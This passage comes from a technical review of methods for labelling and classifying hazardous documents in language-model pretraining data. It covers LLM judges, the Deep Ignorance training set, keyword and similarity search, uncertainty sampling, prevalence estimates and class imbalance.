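The team then used the prompt to label three million pages and selected 258,000 of them to train and test a student, dropping most of the safe pages to balance the classes. The student, HarmFormer, has 149 million parameters and a separate output for each of the five categories. It is a fine-tuned version of Longformer, an encoder built for long texts. Its F1 of 0.85 measures fidelity to the prompt, since the test labels came from the prompt. On 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had released for testing moderation systems, HarmFormer's F1 was 0.73 and the prompt's was 0.80.

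| Toxic pages by category | Prompt's F1 against the experts | HarmFormer's F1 against the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any category | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Scores for hate and violence are low in both columns. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it, which fall near the boundary between topical and toxic. The prompt's labels for these pages were uncertain, and the student learned from them. For self-inflicted harm, the student matched the prompt closely, although the prompt matched the experts rather poorly. The student may have learned a consistent rule that the experts would reject, but the expert set contained only 12 toxic pages in this category,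 so the 0.69 is a rough estimate.

### When the neutral paper is the danger

Mendu and colleagues' rubric distinguishes topical from toxic text mostly by the writer's stance. That suits a developer who doesn't want a model to imitate hatred or encourage self-harm, because the model would pick up the stance in those cases, but it works badly for hazardous knowledge. One question in the WMDP benchmark asks which mutations appeared when a strain of bird flu became airborne in a mammal. A paper that answers it will be neutral, careful and probably concerned with preventing a pandemic. A judge applying the rubric would call the paper topical at most, since the rubric is meant to preserve such pages. The same judge would call an essay praising bioterrorism toxic even if it contained no technical information.

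The distinction between topical and toxic text already causes problems in the category of illegal activities. Its topical examples include tutorials on ethical hacking, and its toxic examples include detailed guides to fraud. A tutorial written for defenders can teach the same technique as one written for criminals, and a language model trained on either would learn it.

A hazard rubric therefore has to measure what the text would enable someone to do. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) takes this approach to computer security requests, sorting them by whether they call for working malicious code or for security knowledge. For a biology document, the equivalent criteria would be whether it concerns a dangerous capability and whether it gives detail specific enough to use, regardless of tone. These are harder to judge than stance, because recognising which detail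 someone would still need takes knowledge of the field. Many concepts also serve harmful and beneficial purposes equally, as *Beyond Data Filtering* notes, so whoever writes the rubric has to choose between removing useful text and keeping dangerous text. And a reader, or a model in training, may assemble something dangerous from several papers that would each be labelled harmless when judged one at a time.

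The middle class is still worth keeping if it is redefined as harmless work in a sensitive field, between unrelated documents and hazardous ones. The developer can then count how many ordinary virology papers the student removes, separately from other harmless documents. A yes-or-no rubric puts those papers in one large negative class with recipes and football reports.

### The Deep Ignorance training set

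O'Brien and colleagues trained their student classifier on labelled text from three sources, each of which supplies something the other two lack. Of the 198,184 documents, 67,517 are labelled hazardous.

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-curated documents (gold) | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites of papers by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
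| Web documents judged by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

The gold documents supply the most trustworthy labels, but those labels are based on where a paper came from rather than an expert's verdict under a rubric. WMDP counts a paper as hazardous if it was used to write the benchmark's questions. It draws its harmless biology papers from the rest of the field, using keywords to exclude papers on the benchmark's topics. That exclusion probably removed many of the harmless papers that most resemble hazardous ones, so a student trained on these papers alone would see few examples near the boundary between harmless and hazardous. Because their filter targets only biology, O'Brien and colleagues also used WMDP's documents on physics, chemistry, economics, law and even offensive cybersecurity as harmless examples.

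The rewrites are meant to keep a student trained on scientific papers from associating the hazardous label with abstracts and citations. For every hazardous paper and a sample of the general biology papers, the team prompted a model to rewrite the text as a lecture transcript, an exam or an article. For lectures and articles, they told the model to keep all the technical terms, numbers and statistical findings while adding explanations. Lectures also had to include rhetorical questions and implied slide changes. For exams, the model was told to write multiple-choice questions on technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. The model is listed as Llama 3.1 8B in the dataset description, but as Llama 3.3 70B in the prompt appendix and the table of compute use.

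Each rewrite keeps the label of its source, so nobody has to judge it again. A hazardous label stays correct only if the dangerous content survives the rewriting. An exam that tests only a paper's harmless background would still be labelled hazardous, and a small rewriting model is more likely than a large one to lose the details that matter. More than seven in ten rewrites are hazardous, compared with about one in five gold documents, so a student could also lower its training error by treating the rewriting model's style as evidence of hazard. The 18,575 rewrites of harmless papers weaken this shortcut but do not remove it, and an equal number of rewrites in each class would have been safer.

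The web documents are included because neither the papers nor the rewrites look much like crawled web pages. O'Brien and colleagues tuned a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B until it did well on their validation documents, then used it to label pages that their keyword list had flagged. These labels mostly teach the student which pages not to filter out. Only one in ten of the hazardous examples is a web document, and the rest are WMDP papers or rewrites of them. What the student classifies as hazardous therefore depends largely on which papers were chosen for WMDP.

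Before training, the team divided the documents into a training set, a validation set for making choices during development, and a test set for the final scores. They put each paper and all its rewrites in the same set. If they had assigned the rewrites at random, the test set would have been full of lectures and exams based on papers in the training set. A student model could then have scored well by memorizing that a certain virus strain or cell line went with the hazardous label, and its score would have been a poor measure of how well it classified papers it had never seen.

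Even with this precaution, the test set's 10,809 hazardous documents include only about 3,500 independent examples, made up of 2,444 gold papers and 1,027 web documents. The other 7,338 are rewrites of those papers. If the student misjudges a paper, it will probably misjudge its rewrites too, so a margin of error calculated from the full count would be too narrow.

### Choosing a judge

The choice of model usually affects the labels more than the wording of the prompt does. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's right-or-wrong task, the ten models judged 600 answers to difficult exam questions and were correct 96.5 percent of the time on average. But the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones varied by up to 56 percentage points between models, while a detailed prompt lowered it by 29 points. Two equally accurate judges could therefore produce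 different hazard filters, one that misses dangerous documents and one that flags harmless ones. The accuracy figure is somewhat uncertain because, for most questions, the researchers treated the judges' near-unanimous verdict as the correct one.

A prompt tuned for one model may fail on another. When Mendu and colleagues ran their GPT-4o prompt on Gemini 2 Flash, the F1 on toxic pages fell from 0.83 to 0.64. It was 0.35 on Gemma 2 27B and 0.06 on a version of DeepSeek's R1, which had a recall of 3 percent. These models might have done much better with their own prompts. The model and prompt are in effect a single judge, so a developer who upgrades the model has to test the pair again.

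Researchers usually test a candidate judge on a small set of documents labelled by hand. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) compared twelve models on 100 texts, prompting each in English and in Romanian. They chose Gemma 3 12B with a Romanian prompt, whose typical error on the 0-to-5 scale of educational value was 0.96 points, and had it label over a million documents. Size was a poor guide to accuracy, as this 12-billion-parameter model did at least as well as models with 70 billion. The language of the prompt also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 1.00 with English instructions and 1.48 with Romanian ones, and only two of the twelve models did better in Romanian.

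A hundred texts are enough to reject a bad judge but too few to rank good ones, such as the four candidates with errors between 0.96 and 1.00. The chosen model got 69 percent of the topic labels right and the best models 73 percent, a gap smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about 4.6 points. According to the paper's main text, 50 of the texts were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept the scores of FineWeb-Edu's own student model, although an appendix credits all 100 annotations to one student volunteer. If the main text is right, the comparison partly rewarded agreement with another small classifier rather than with a human.

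Negoiță and colleagues also counted how often each model ignored the required answer format, and the counts ranged from 0 to 71. A developer of a hazard filter should examine such failures closely, because a judge trained to refuse dangerous requests might also decline to label the most dangerous documents. Dropping the failures would then remove the examples the training set most needs. The *Prompt Bank* project recorded every unusable answer as an error.

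Some developers avoid the choice by using several judges. The *Prompt Bank* labels come from a majority vote of five models from four companies. If each model were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.1 percent of the time. But language models learn from much the same web text, so their errors are not independent, and using models from different companies only reduces the overlap. The project measured how much the five models agreed but did not check their labels against human judgments. Since models can agree on the same mistake, the accuracy of the vote is unknown.

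*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful test, because it compares labels by the student model trained on them. Li, Zeller and colleagues wanted to train a language model only on material that an American child would meet by the end of fifth grade. Their filter removes advanced knowledge instead of dangerous knowledge, but the problem is similar, and in both cases one kind of error is worse than the other. When the judge's votes tied, they chose the higher grade, because letting advanced text through would do more harm than losing some simple text.

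Their judge was Gemini 3 Flash with several prompts based on published curriculum standards. Two automatic optimisers rewrote these prompts, and one of them ran for 50 rounds and favoured versions with higher precision on validation texts. None of the resulting labelling methods was clearly more accurate than the others, so the team trained a classifier on each set of labels and kept the method whose classifier did best. They also compared a classifier trained on labels that were consistent across different Gemini prompts with one trained on labels on which Gemini and a Llama model agreed. The Gemini-only classifier was more accurate and let through less of the advanced text. The team suspect that requiring agreement between models discards ambiguous documents near the boundary, which are the most useful for training, but they did not test this. If they are right, that is a reason not to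 discard disputed documents, but it is not a reason to avoid labelling them by panel vote, which keeps every document in the training set.

Li, Zeller and colleagues also asked the judge how confident it was and gave more weight to confident votes. This didn't improve the results, because the stated confidence was poorly calibrated, meaning that it didn't match how often the judge was right. A developer who wants soft labels should therefore be wary of asking the judge for a percentage. The share of prompts or models that vote "hazardous" is a cruder measure, but it is based on repeated judgments. Running the full set of prompts cost $0.0066 per document. That is inexpensive for a training sample, at $6,600 for a million documents, but labeling all of FineWeb-Edu would cost about $46 million.

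### What experts add, and what secrecy prevents

Almost anyone can say whether a sentence is insulting. Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid members of the public about £10 an hour to rate toxicity, and averaged 15 ratings for each sentence. Averaging public ratings wouldn't help with a paper on reverse genetics, because most readers can't tell a routine method from the step that makes a virus more dangerous. Few people can, and some of them work for governments that restrict what they may disclose.

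Experts' labels therefore go furthest when a model extends them to more pages. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 pages, and a model using a prompt tuned on those pages labelled three million, or about 6,000 for each page the experts read. Experts can also write the rubric and settle the documents on which judges disagree. Perhaps most importantly, they provide a standard that doesn't come from a model. Disagreements between experts also put a rough limit on what a filter can achieve. If two specialists following the same guidelines reach an alpha of 0.77, a judge that agreed almost perfectly with one of them would be learning that person's habits.

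Developers often don't check a model judge against people, or don't make clear whether people or a model produced the labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8 percent of the studies that used a model as a judge had validated it against people. Maini and colleagues describe the 10,000 examples behind their classifier as labelled by GPT-4 in one place and as "expert-annotated" in another. They also compared classifiers using held-out model-generated scores as the ground truth, so a good result shows only that a classifier agrees with the judge. If a classifier was built to avoid missing harmful documents, its false positives can then go unnoticed until someone reads the documents it flagged. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had labelled severe. Reviewers confirmed that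 label for 2.7 percent of them and found 61 percent benign.

Secrecy makes expert labels even scarcer. An attacker could use a list of the documents that specialists consider most dangerous to decide what to read, even if every document were public. WMDP's hazardous papers are available only on application, and O'Brien and colleagues redacted the categories in their judge's prompt. These precautions are reasonable, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether the rubric is good or applying it to another corpus.

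Nuclear weapons experts may be unable to share real examples even with the classifier's developer. Anthropic describes a way around this in a classifier it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear arsenal. The classifier screens conversations with Claude rather than training documents, but the labelling problem is similar. After a year of probing Claude models in a secure environment, NNSA staff listed signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of harmful and benign test prompts, so it didn't have to share users' conversations. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic made changes,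 and they repeated the process.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so only the remaining quarter tested for false positives. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of benign prompts could still make no errors on a sample that small. Once in use, the classifier did produce false positives, including on conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic observes that its synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while real conversations often fell in between.

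Text generated to fit a label tends to be a typical member of its class, but developers most need an expert's opinion on borderline documents. This weakness applies wherever developers use generated text for labels, including in the tests of Anthropic's pretraining filters. Also, if the NNSA left an indicator off the list because it was classified, Anthropic could not have written prompts to test for it, and its classifier would recognise that indicator only by chance.

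## Finding rare hazardous documents to label

The simplest way to choose documents for a teacher to label is to draw them at random. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a million random documents contain about a thousand hazardous ones. A language-model judge can label a million documents for several thousand dollars, which a well-funded developer might pay. An expert who spent a minute on each document would need about eight working years, nearly all of them spent on harmless documents.

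Broad sampling works well enough when the target is less rare. *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie, 2025) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to label 400,000 paragraphs from open-access medical papers, then trained a student on the labels. The student identified about 2 million of 133 million paragraphs, or 1.5 percent, as descriptions of individual patients' cases. If the labelled sample had the same proportion, it contained about 6,000 such paragraphs.

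For rarer targets, developers first use a low-compute method to pick out documents that are more likely to be hazardous, then label those. These methods all start from what the developer already knows about the hazard, and each misses different hazardous documents that the developer doesn't know to look for.

### Keyword lists

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from the 15,231 hazardous papers in their training set. Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text, then confirmed in a second pass that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences, a cut-off they chose using their validation documents. Web pages containing two or more of the remaining 6,178 terms went on to the next stage.

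A random sample of the list includes "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme found in most molecular biology laboratories, and *Aedes albopictus*, a common mosquito. Matching pages against the list therefore selects for a subject area, and most of the matches are ordinary biology. These pages are still useful to label because they provide difficult harmless examples.

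How much a list helps depends on how much of the corpus it matches:

share of matched pages that are hazardous = prevalence × recall / share of corpus matched

O'Brien and colleagues' list matched 8.42 percent of their corpus. Even if it caught every hazardous page, such pages would be only about 12 times (1 / 0.0842) as common among the matches as in a random sample. A shorter list of more specific terms could raise that ratio, but it would probably miss more hazardous pages.

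Keywords miss pages that describe a method in everyday language, misspell the technical terms or use a trade name. The two-term rule also favours long documents, which have more chances to match by accident. The largest gap is probably in topics the original papers didn't cover, since the list has no terms for them. An over-inclusive prompt like the one Mendu and colleagues used doesn't depend on particular words, but it requires a language-model call for every page.

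### Neighbours of known examples

An encoder turns each document into a vector, called an embedding, and documents with similar content usually have embeddings that are close together. A developer can take a known hazardous paper, find the documents in the corpus with the nearest embeddings, and send them to the teacher to label. This can find a lecture that covers the same method in different words.

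The best-known measurements of this approach on very rare targets come from image search. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called SEALS. In active learning, a partly trained classifier influences which examples get labelled next. For each concept, such as a particular kind of animal, the team started with five images of it and 95 random images of other things. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of these 100 images, used it to choose 100 more for labelling, retrained, and continued until they had 2,000 labels. SEALS chooses only among the nearest neighbours of labelled images, usually 100 for each, so it doesn't have to score the whole collection in every round.

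In the first experiment, each of 450 concepts appeared in between 0.114 and 0.203 percent of about 640,000 images, so a random draw of 2,000 images would contain about two to four examples of each concept. The team compared two ways of choosing images to label, taking either those most likely to show the concept or those the classifier was least certain about. They measured the resulting classifier by mean average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

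| How the classifier chose | Searched | Share of examples found | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to show the concept | All images | 74.5% | 0.693 |
| Most likely to show the concept | Neighbours only | 74.2% | 0.692 |
| Least certain | All images | 57.2% | 0.695 |
| Least certain | Neighbours only | 56.9% | 0.695 |

Random labelling gave a mean average precision of 0.436, and labelling every image gave 0.699. With about 0.3 percent of the labels, the classifiers did nearly as well as with all of them.

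The neighbour search saved computation but by itself barely helped find examples. When Coleman and colleagues drew images at random from the neighbours, they found less than one percentage point more of the examples than when they drew from the whole collection. The small gain is not very surprising, because 95 of the 100 starting images were of something else and SEALS looked up their neighbours too. A developer who searches only around known hazardous documents should get a pool with a higher share of hazardous documents, but would still need a classifier to sort it.

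The reduction in computation matters most for very large collections. On 10 billion images, SEALS limited selection to about 0.1 percent of the images. Each selection round ran in seconds on one machine, whereas scoring every image took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores. Mean average precision was 0.504 with SEALS and 0.508 without it. SEALS also collected about a hundred times as many examples as random sampling.

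Similarity search works less well when the examples are scattered. Coleman and colleagues linked each image to its nearest neighbours and measured what share of a concept's examples fell in the largest connected group. In a second collection of 6.8 million images, that group held 84 percent of the monster truck examples, and SEALS reached an average precision of 0.79. For "interaction", the group held 15 percent of the examples, and average precision was 0.24. The difference is partly because "interaction" is a vague concept, and even a classifier trained on every label reached only 0.37. But a search that moves from neighbour to neighbour can also miss a separate group of examples.

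A hazard rubric is likely to cover several such groups, because papers on viral vectors and essays on the history of bioterrorism have little text in common. The developer should therefore start from known examples in every category of the rubric. The method may also work less well on documents than on images, because the embedding of a long review mostly reflects its general subject and one dangerous paragraph may barely change it. The developer may need to embed passages separately.

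Embedding a corpus means running an encoder over every document, which takes about as much compute as running a student of the same size. Searching only a random subset takes less compute, but Coleman and colleagues found this a poor substitute for SEALS in their two smaller collections, where some concepts had only a hundred or so examples. This is less of a problem in a web corpus. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, a random tenth of 410 million documents would still contain 41,000 hazardous ones, far more than most developers would label.

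### Uncertain documents and score bands

Once a developer has a rough classifier, they can have the teacher label the documents it finds hardest. This is called uncertainty sampling. If the classifier gives a document a probability *p* of being hazardous, its uncertainty is the entropy

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* is 0.5. With only two classes, choosing by entropy is the same as choosing the scores nearest to 0.5. These documents are often the most useful for deciding where the boundary should lie. As the table above shows, though, uncertainty sampling finds fewer examples of a rare class than taking the highest scores does.

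Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, used classifier scores to choose difficult chatbot requests for human annotation. They trained three copies of ModernBERT-large, the encoder O'Brien and colleagues used as their student model, on a tenth of a public dataset of safe and harmful prompts. They used these models to score the rest and kept the prompts with an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students annotated prompts from this range, and 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts remained after quality checks.

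The band contained difficult cases. In the dataset, 70 percent of the selected prompts were labeled adversarial, meaning that the writer had disguised the request. The annotators' labels differed from the original ones on 27.5 percent of prompts, with slightly more changes from safe to harmful than the reverse. The annotators also disagreed with one another (Cohen's kappa was only 0.55), so some of the changes probably reflect ambiguity. With the same prompts and training method, a student trained on the new labels had an average F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the old labels.

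That experiment tests the new labels, not how Ferrao and colleagues chose the prompts. To show that the band was worth using, they would have needed to annotate an equal number of random prompts and train a student on those. Each annotator also worked on a different slice of the band, so an apparent difference between low and high scores could partly be a difference between annotators. Averaging the three models' scores also hides disagreement, since 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same average as three scores of 0.5. Disagreement may be a better reason to ask a human.

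When choosing documents to label for a hazard filter, the right score range may be far from 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that scored above 0.0105. Labelling documents between 0.35 and 0.65, all well above that threshold, would have taught their student little about the documents near it.

More seriously, uncertainty sampling misses documents that the classifier confidently misclassifies. A classifier trained on scientific papers might give a hazardous forum post a score of 0.001, which is too low for any band around the threshold to include. The developer can reduce this problem by labelling a fixed number of documents from every score band, including the lowest. Most documents sampled from the lowest band will be labelled harmless, but the few that aren't will reveal kinds of hazardous document that the classifier doesn't recognise.

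### Repeated rounds of search and labelling

Developers can combine these methods and repeat them, so that each round's labels improve the next round's search. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier. Some of the content OpenAI looked for was as rare as a developer of hazard filters might expect hazardous documents to be. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful content with threats.

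In each round, the team scored a large random sample of user traffic with the current classifier. From this sample, they chose some documents to label at random, some at random from those above a score threshold, and some with scores closest to 0.5. They then weighted each source of text in proportion to the square root of its size so that common sources didn't crowd out the others. A source with a hundred times as many samples got ten times the weight.

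Markov and colleagues tested the procedure over three rounds, starting with 6,000 labelled texts from public data. In each round, they scored 500,000 samples and added about 2,000 of them to the training set. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with samples chosen purely at random.

| Content | Share of random samples | Share of selected samples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 times |
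| Violent | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 times |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Hateful, with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |

About 40 percent of the selected samples had at least one kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4 percent of the random ones. After three rounds, the classifiers trained on selected samples did better in every category than those trained on random samples. The experiment does not show how much each of the three ways of drawing samples contributed, because the team tested them only together.

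Even after a 22-fold increase to 0.67 percent, a round of 2,000 labels yields only about 13 threatening messages, where random sampling would yield fewer than one. For some of the rarest categories, the team still had too few examples after several rounds, so they prompted a language model with the examples they had and sent the generated texts to be labelled.

Repeated rounds also tend to turn up more of the same kind of document. If the first hazardous examples are all about influenza, the classifier learns to find documents about influenza, and the next round adds more of them. Near-duplicates also waste labels. In the experiment with 10 billion images, choosing the examples most likely to be positive trained a poor classifier, which Coleman and colleagues attribute to redundant images. A web corpus contains many copies of the same article, so a developer should remove duplicates or limit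 how many documents come from one cluster. But variety alone is not enough. Coleman and colleagues also tried spreading labels as widely as possible over the collection, and this never did better than random sampling, because a rare concept occupies so little of the space.

When a round turns up few new hazardous documents, the developer can't tell from the search results whether the search has found nearly all of them or is stuck in one region.

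All this evidence comes from images, user prompts and moderation, and the two studies with full comparisons are four and six years old. O'Brien and colleagues labelled web pages that matched keywords, but they do not report comparing this with other ways of choosing pages. A full comparison for a hazard filter would give each method the same labelling budget, train a student on each set of labels, and test all the students on the same random sample of the corpus. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison. A developer can reasonably expect a large gain over random sampling, but does not have good reason to prefer a particular combination of methods.

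### How common hazardous documents are

The figures in *Deep Ignorance* give a rough estimate of how rare hazardous documents are in a real corpus. The keyword list matched 8.42 percent of 410 million documents, or about 34.5 million. Llama 3.3 70B judged 74,865 of the matched pages and labelled 8,538 of them hazardous, which is 11.4 percent. Multiplying the two shares gives the prevalence:

0.0842 × 0.114 = 0.0096

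That is about 1 percent, or 3.9 million documents. A random sample of 74,865 pages would have contained about 720 hazardous ones, so selecting pages with the keyword list yielded about 12 times as many for the same number of labels.

With so many labels, random error in the estimate is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. The estimate also depends on three assumptions, which matter much more. The first is that the judged pages are a random sample of the matched pages. O'Brien and colleagues call them a sample but don't say how they drew them. The second is that Llama's labels are right. Llama was prompted to answer "hazardous" in borderline cases, which probably makes the estimate too high. The third is that there are no hazardous pages outside the matched pages.

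The list's recall of 98 percent seems to support the last of these assumptions. It does not, and the reported numbers show why. The first test set contained 9,782 hazardous documents, all of them WMDP papers or rewrites of those papers. A recall of 98.02 percent means that the list matched about 9,588 and missed 194. The second test set added 1,027 web pages that Llama had labelled hazardous. If the list matched every one of them, its recall on the larger set would be

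(9,588 + 1,027) / (9,782 + 1,027) = 98.21%

which is exactly the figure that O'Brien and colleagues report. The same assumption about the harmless web pages also reproduces the fall in precision between the two sets. The list could hardly have missed any of these pages, because Llama judged only pages that the list had already matched. The slight rise in recall comes from how the team built the test set and tells us nothing about hazardous web pages in general.

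The 98 percent recall on papers was measured on material that favoured the list, because its terms came from other WMDP papers on the same topics. The lectures and articles also favoured it, because the rewriting model was instructed to keep all the technical terms. Recall on web pages could be much lower. If the list matched three quarters of the hazardous pages, their true prevalence would be 1.3 percent; if it matched half, it would be 1.9 percent.

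With its threshold at 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. This is close to the estimate of 0.96 percent but doesn't independently confirm it. The student had learned from the same Llama labels, and it read only pages that the keyword list had passed to it, so it would have missed whatever the list missed.

The developer could test the assumption directly by having a judge label random pages that the list did not match. If the judge labelled 10,000 of them and found none hazardous, the true share would be below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. That would mean at most about 113,000 hazardous pages among the 375 million unmatched ones, compared with 3.9 million among the matched pages, so the list's recall would be at least 97 percent. If the judge instead found ten hazardous pages, the best estimate would be 375,000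 missed pages and a recall of 91 percent. Someone would have to check those ten by hand, though, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand would also flag about ten. Labelling the 10,000 pages would cost $66 at the price Li, Zeller and colleagues paid for their grade-level labels.

The estimate that 1 percent of documents are hazardous should not be applied to other corpora. The documents came from DCLM, a web corpus already filtered for quality with the fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM*, so hazardous documents are probably rarer in a raw crawl. They would certainly be rarer under a rubric limited to truly dangerous material.

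### Correcting for how documents were chosen

Labels from a selective search describe the documents that the developer chose and not the corpus. The developer can correct for this if they draw documents at random with known probabilities. Let *qᵢ* be the probability that document *i* was chosen for labelling, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if it turned out to be hazardous and 0 if not. For a corpus of *N* documents,

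estimated prevalence = (1 / *N*) × Σ *yᵢ* / *qᵢ*

where the sum runs over the labelled documents. This is called inverse-probability weighting. A document with a one in twenty chance of selection counts twenty times, because it stands for about twenty documents like it. A hazardous document adds 1 / *qᵢ* to the sum with probability *qᵢ* and otherwise adds nothing. On average it adds exactly 1, so the estimate is correct on average.

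In a hypothetical corpus of 10 million documents, 10,000 are hazardous. A rough classifier scores every document, and the developer labels a different fraction of the documents in each score range.

| Score | Documents | Labelled | Weight | Hazardous documents found | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 180,000 | 9,000 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
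| Below 0.05 | 9,800,000 | 9,800 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 28,800 | | 3,102 | 10,000 |

Of the labelled documents, 10.8 percent are hazardous, more than a hundred times the true prevalence of 0.1 percent. The raw labels also overstate the share of hazardous documents that score above 0.05. In the labelled set, 3,100 out of 3,102 do, a recall of 99.9 percent. With the weights, the figure is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80 percent.

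The weighted estimate depends heavily on the two hazardous documents in the lowest band. If the sample from that band had contained none, as it would about one time in seven, the estimated total would have been 8,000 and the estimated recall 100 percent. If it had contained four, the estimated recall would have been 67 percent. The developer could reduce this uncertainty by labeling more documents from the lowest band and fewer from the top one, but would then find fewer hazardous documents for training.

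Weights can't correct for documents that had no chance of selection. For example, *qᵢ* is zero for all of O'Brien and colleagues' unmatched pages, so weighting the matched pages can't recover the unmatched pages' share. The same problem arises if a developer always takes the 2,000 highest or most uncertain scores, because every other document then has a selection probability of zero. Drawing from all the documents at random, with higher probabilities for those scores, avoids this. If a document could have been chosen in several rounds, its overall selection probability is 1 minus the probability that it was chosen in none of them, so the developer has to record the selection probabilities from each round.

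Selective labelling also affects the student, because it changes how much each kind of page counts in training. Choosing pages by keyword or score does not in itself change how often a given kind of page is hazardous, since the choice depends only on the text. In the invented corpus, documents scoring below 0.05 make up 98 percent of the corpus but only 34 percent of the labels. A student that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would make 98 mistakes in its training data and 98,000 in the corpus. Multiplying each document's contribution to the training error by its weight corrects the balance, but it also makes a single wrong label in the lowest band as influential as a thousand others. A developer might reasonably limit the largest weights and accept some bias.

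O'Brien and colleagues needed this correction less because they ran their student model only on keyword-matched pages, the same kind it was trained on. If a developer ran the same student on the whole corpus to find hazardous documents the keywords had missed, it would have to classify hundreds of millions of pages unlike any of the web pages in its training set.

Adding documents because they are known to be hazardous creates a different bias, since it changes how often a given kind of text carries the hazardous label. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples from a public dataset, and 17 of them were hateful. A hazard filter trained on a collection of dangerous papers could similarly learn to flag the name of a virus. Weights based on selection probabilities don't apply here because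 the papers weren't drawn at random. The developer instead needs to add harmless documents that mention the same virus to the training data.

A small random sample of the whole corpus, kept out of training, gives unbiased estimates of prevalence and of how many harmless documents the student flags, without relying on any of these weights. It estimates recall much less precisely. With the same 28,800 labels as in the example, a random sample would contain about 29 hazardous documents, so an estimated recall of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

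## Sample size, class imbalance and the threshold

Even a selective search usually produces a training set of mostly harmless documents. In O'Brien and colleagues' training set, Llama labelled only 11 percent of the keyword-matched pages as hazardous. This imbalance lowers a student's scores, so a threshold of 0.5 can let most hazardous documents through. It also gives the student few hazardous examples to learn from. Developers can correct the low scores with simple arithmetic, but the shortage of examples is harder to fix.

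### Training on mostly harmless text

Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its cross-entropy loss, which for each document is −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 training documents are hazardous. A student that gives every document a 0.5 probability of being hazardous has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives every document a probability of 0.001 instead, its average loss falls to 0.008. It can therefore remove nearly all of its loss without learning to tell hazardous documents from harmless ones. With the batches of 64 documents that O'Brien and colleagues used, about 94 percent of batches would also contain no hazardous documents.

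A low score can be correct even when the document is hazardous. If one in twenty documents of a certain kind is hazardous, a calibrated student would score every document of that kind 0.05, and a threshold of 0.5 would let them all through, including the hazardous ones. This minimizes total errors, which is the right aim only if missing a hazardous document is no worse than discarding a harmless one.

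### Weighting, repetition and added text

A developer can rebalance the training data by oversampling, which repeats each hazardous document; undersampling, which drops some of the harmless ones; or loss weighting, which multiplies the loss on each hazardous document by a number *w*. Repeating every hazardous document *w* times, weighting its loss by *w*, and keeping one in *w* harmless documents all have the same effect on the expected balance. In practice, they differ because a student can memorise repeated documents, and undersampling discards useful ones.

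*A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) tested these methods on images, with a rare class that made up 1 percent of the training data. Undersampling left only 188 to 249 images to train on, spread over 80 to 125 species. Loss weighting consistently beat undersampling and oversampling. It also beat focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label. With γ set to 2, a document that the student labels correctly with 90 percent confidence contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, so difficult documents dominate training. Focal loss also distorts the scores, so they no longer estimate probabilities directly.

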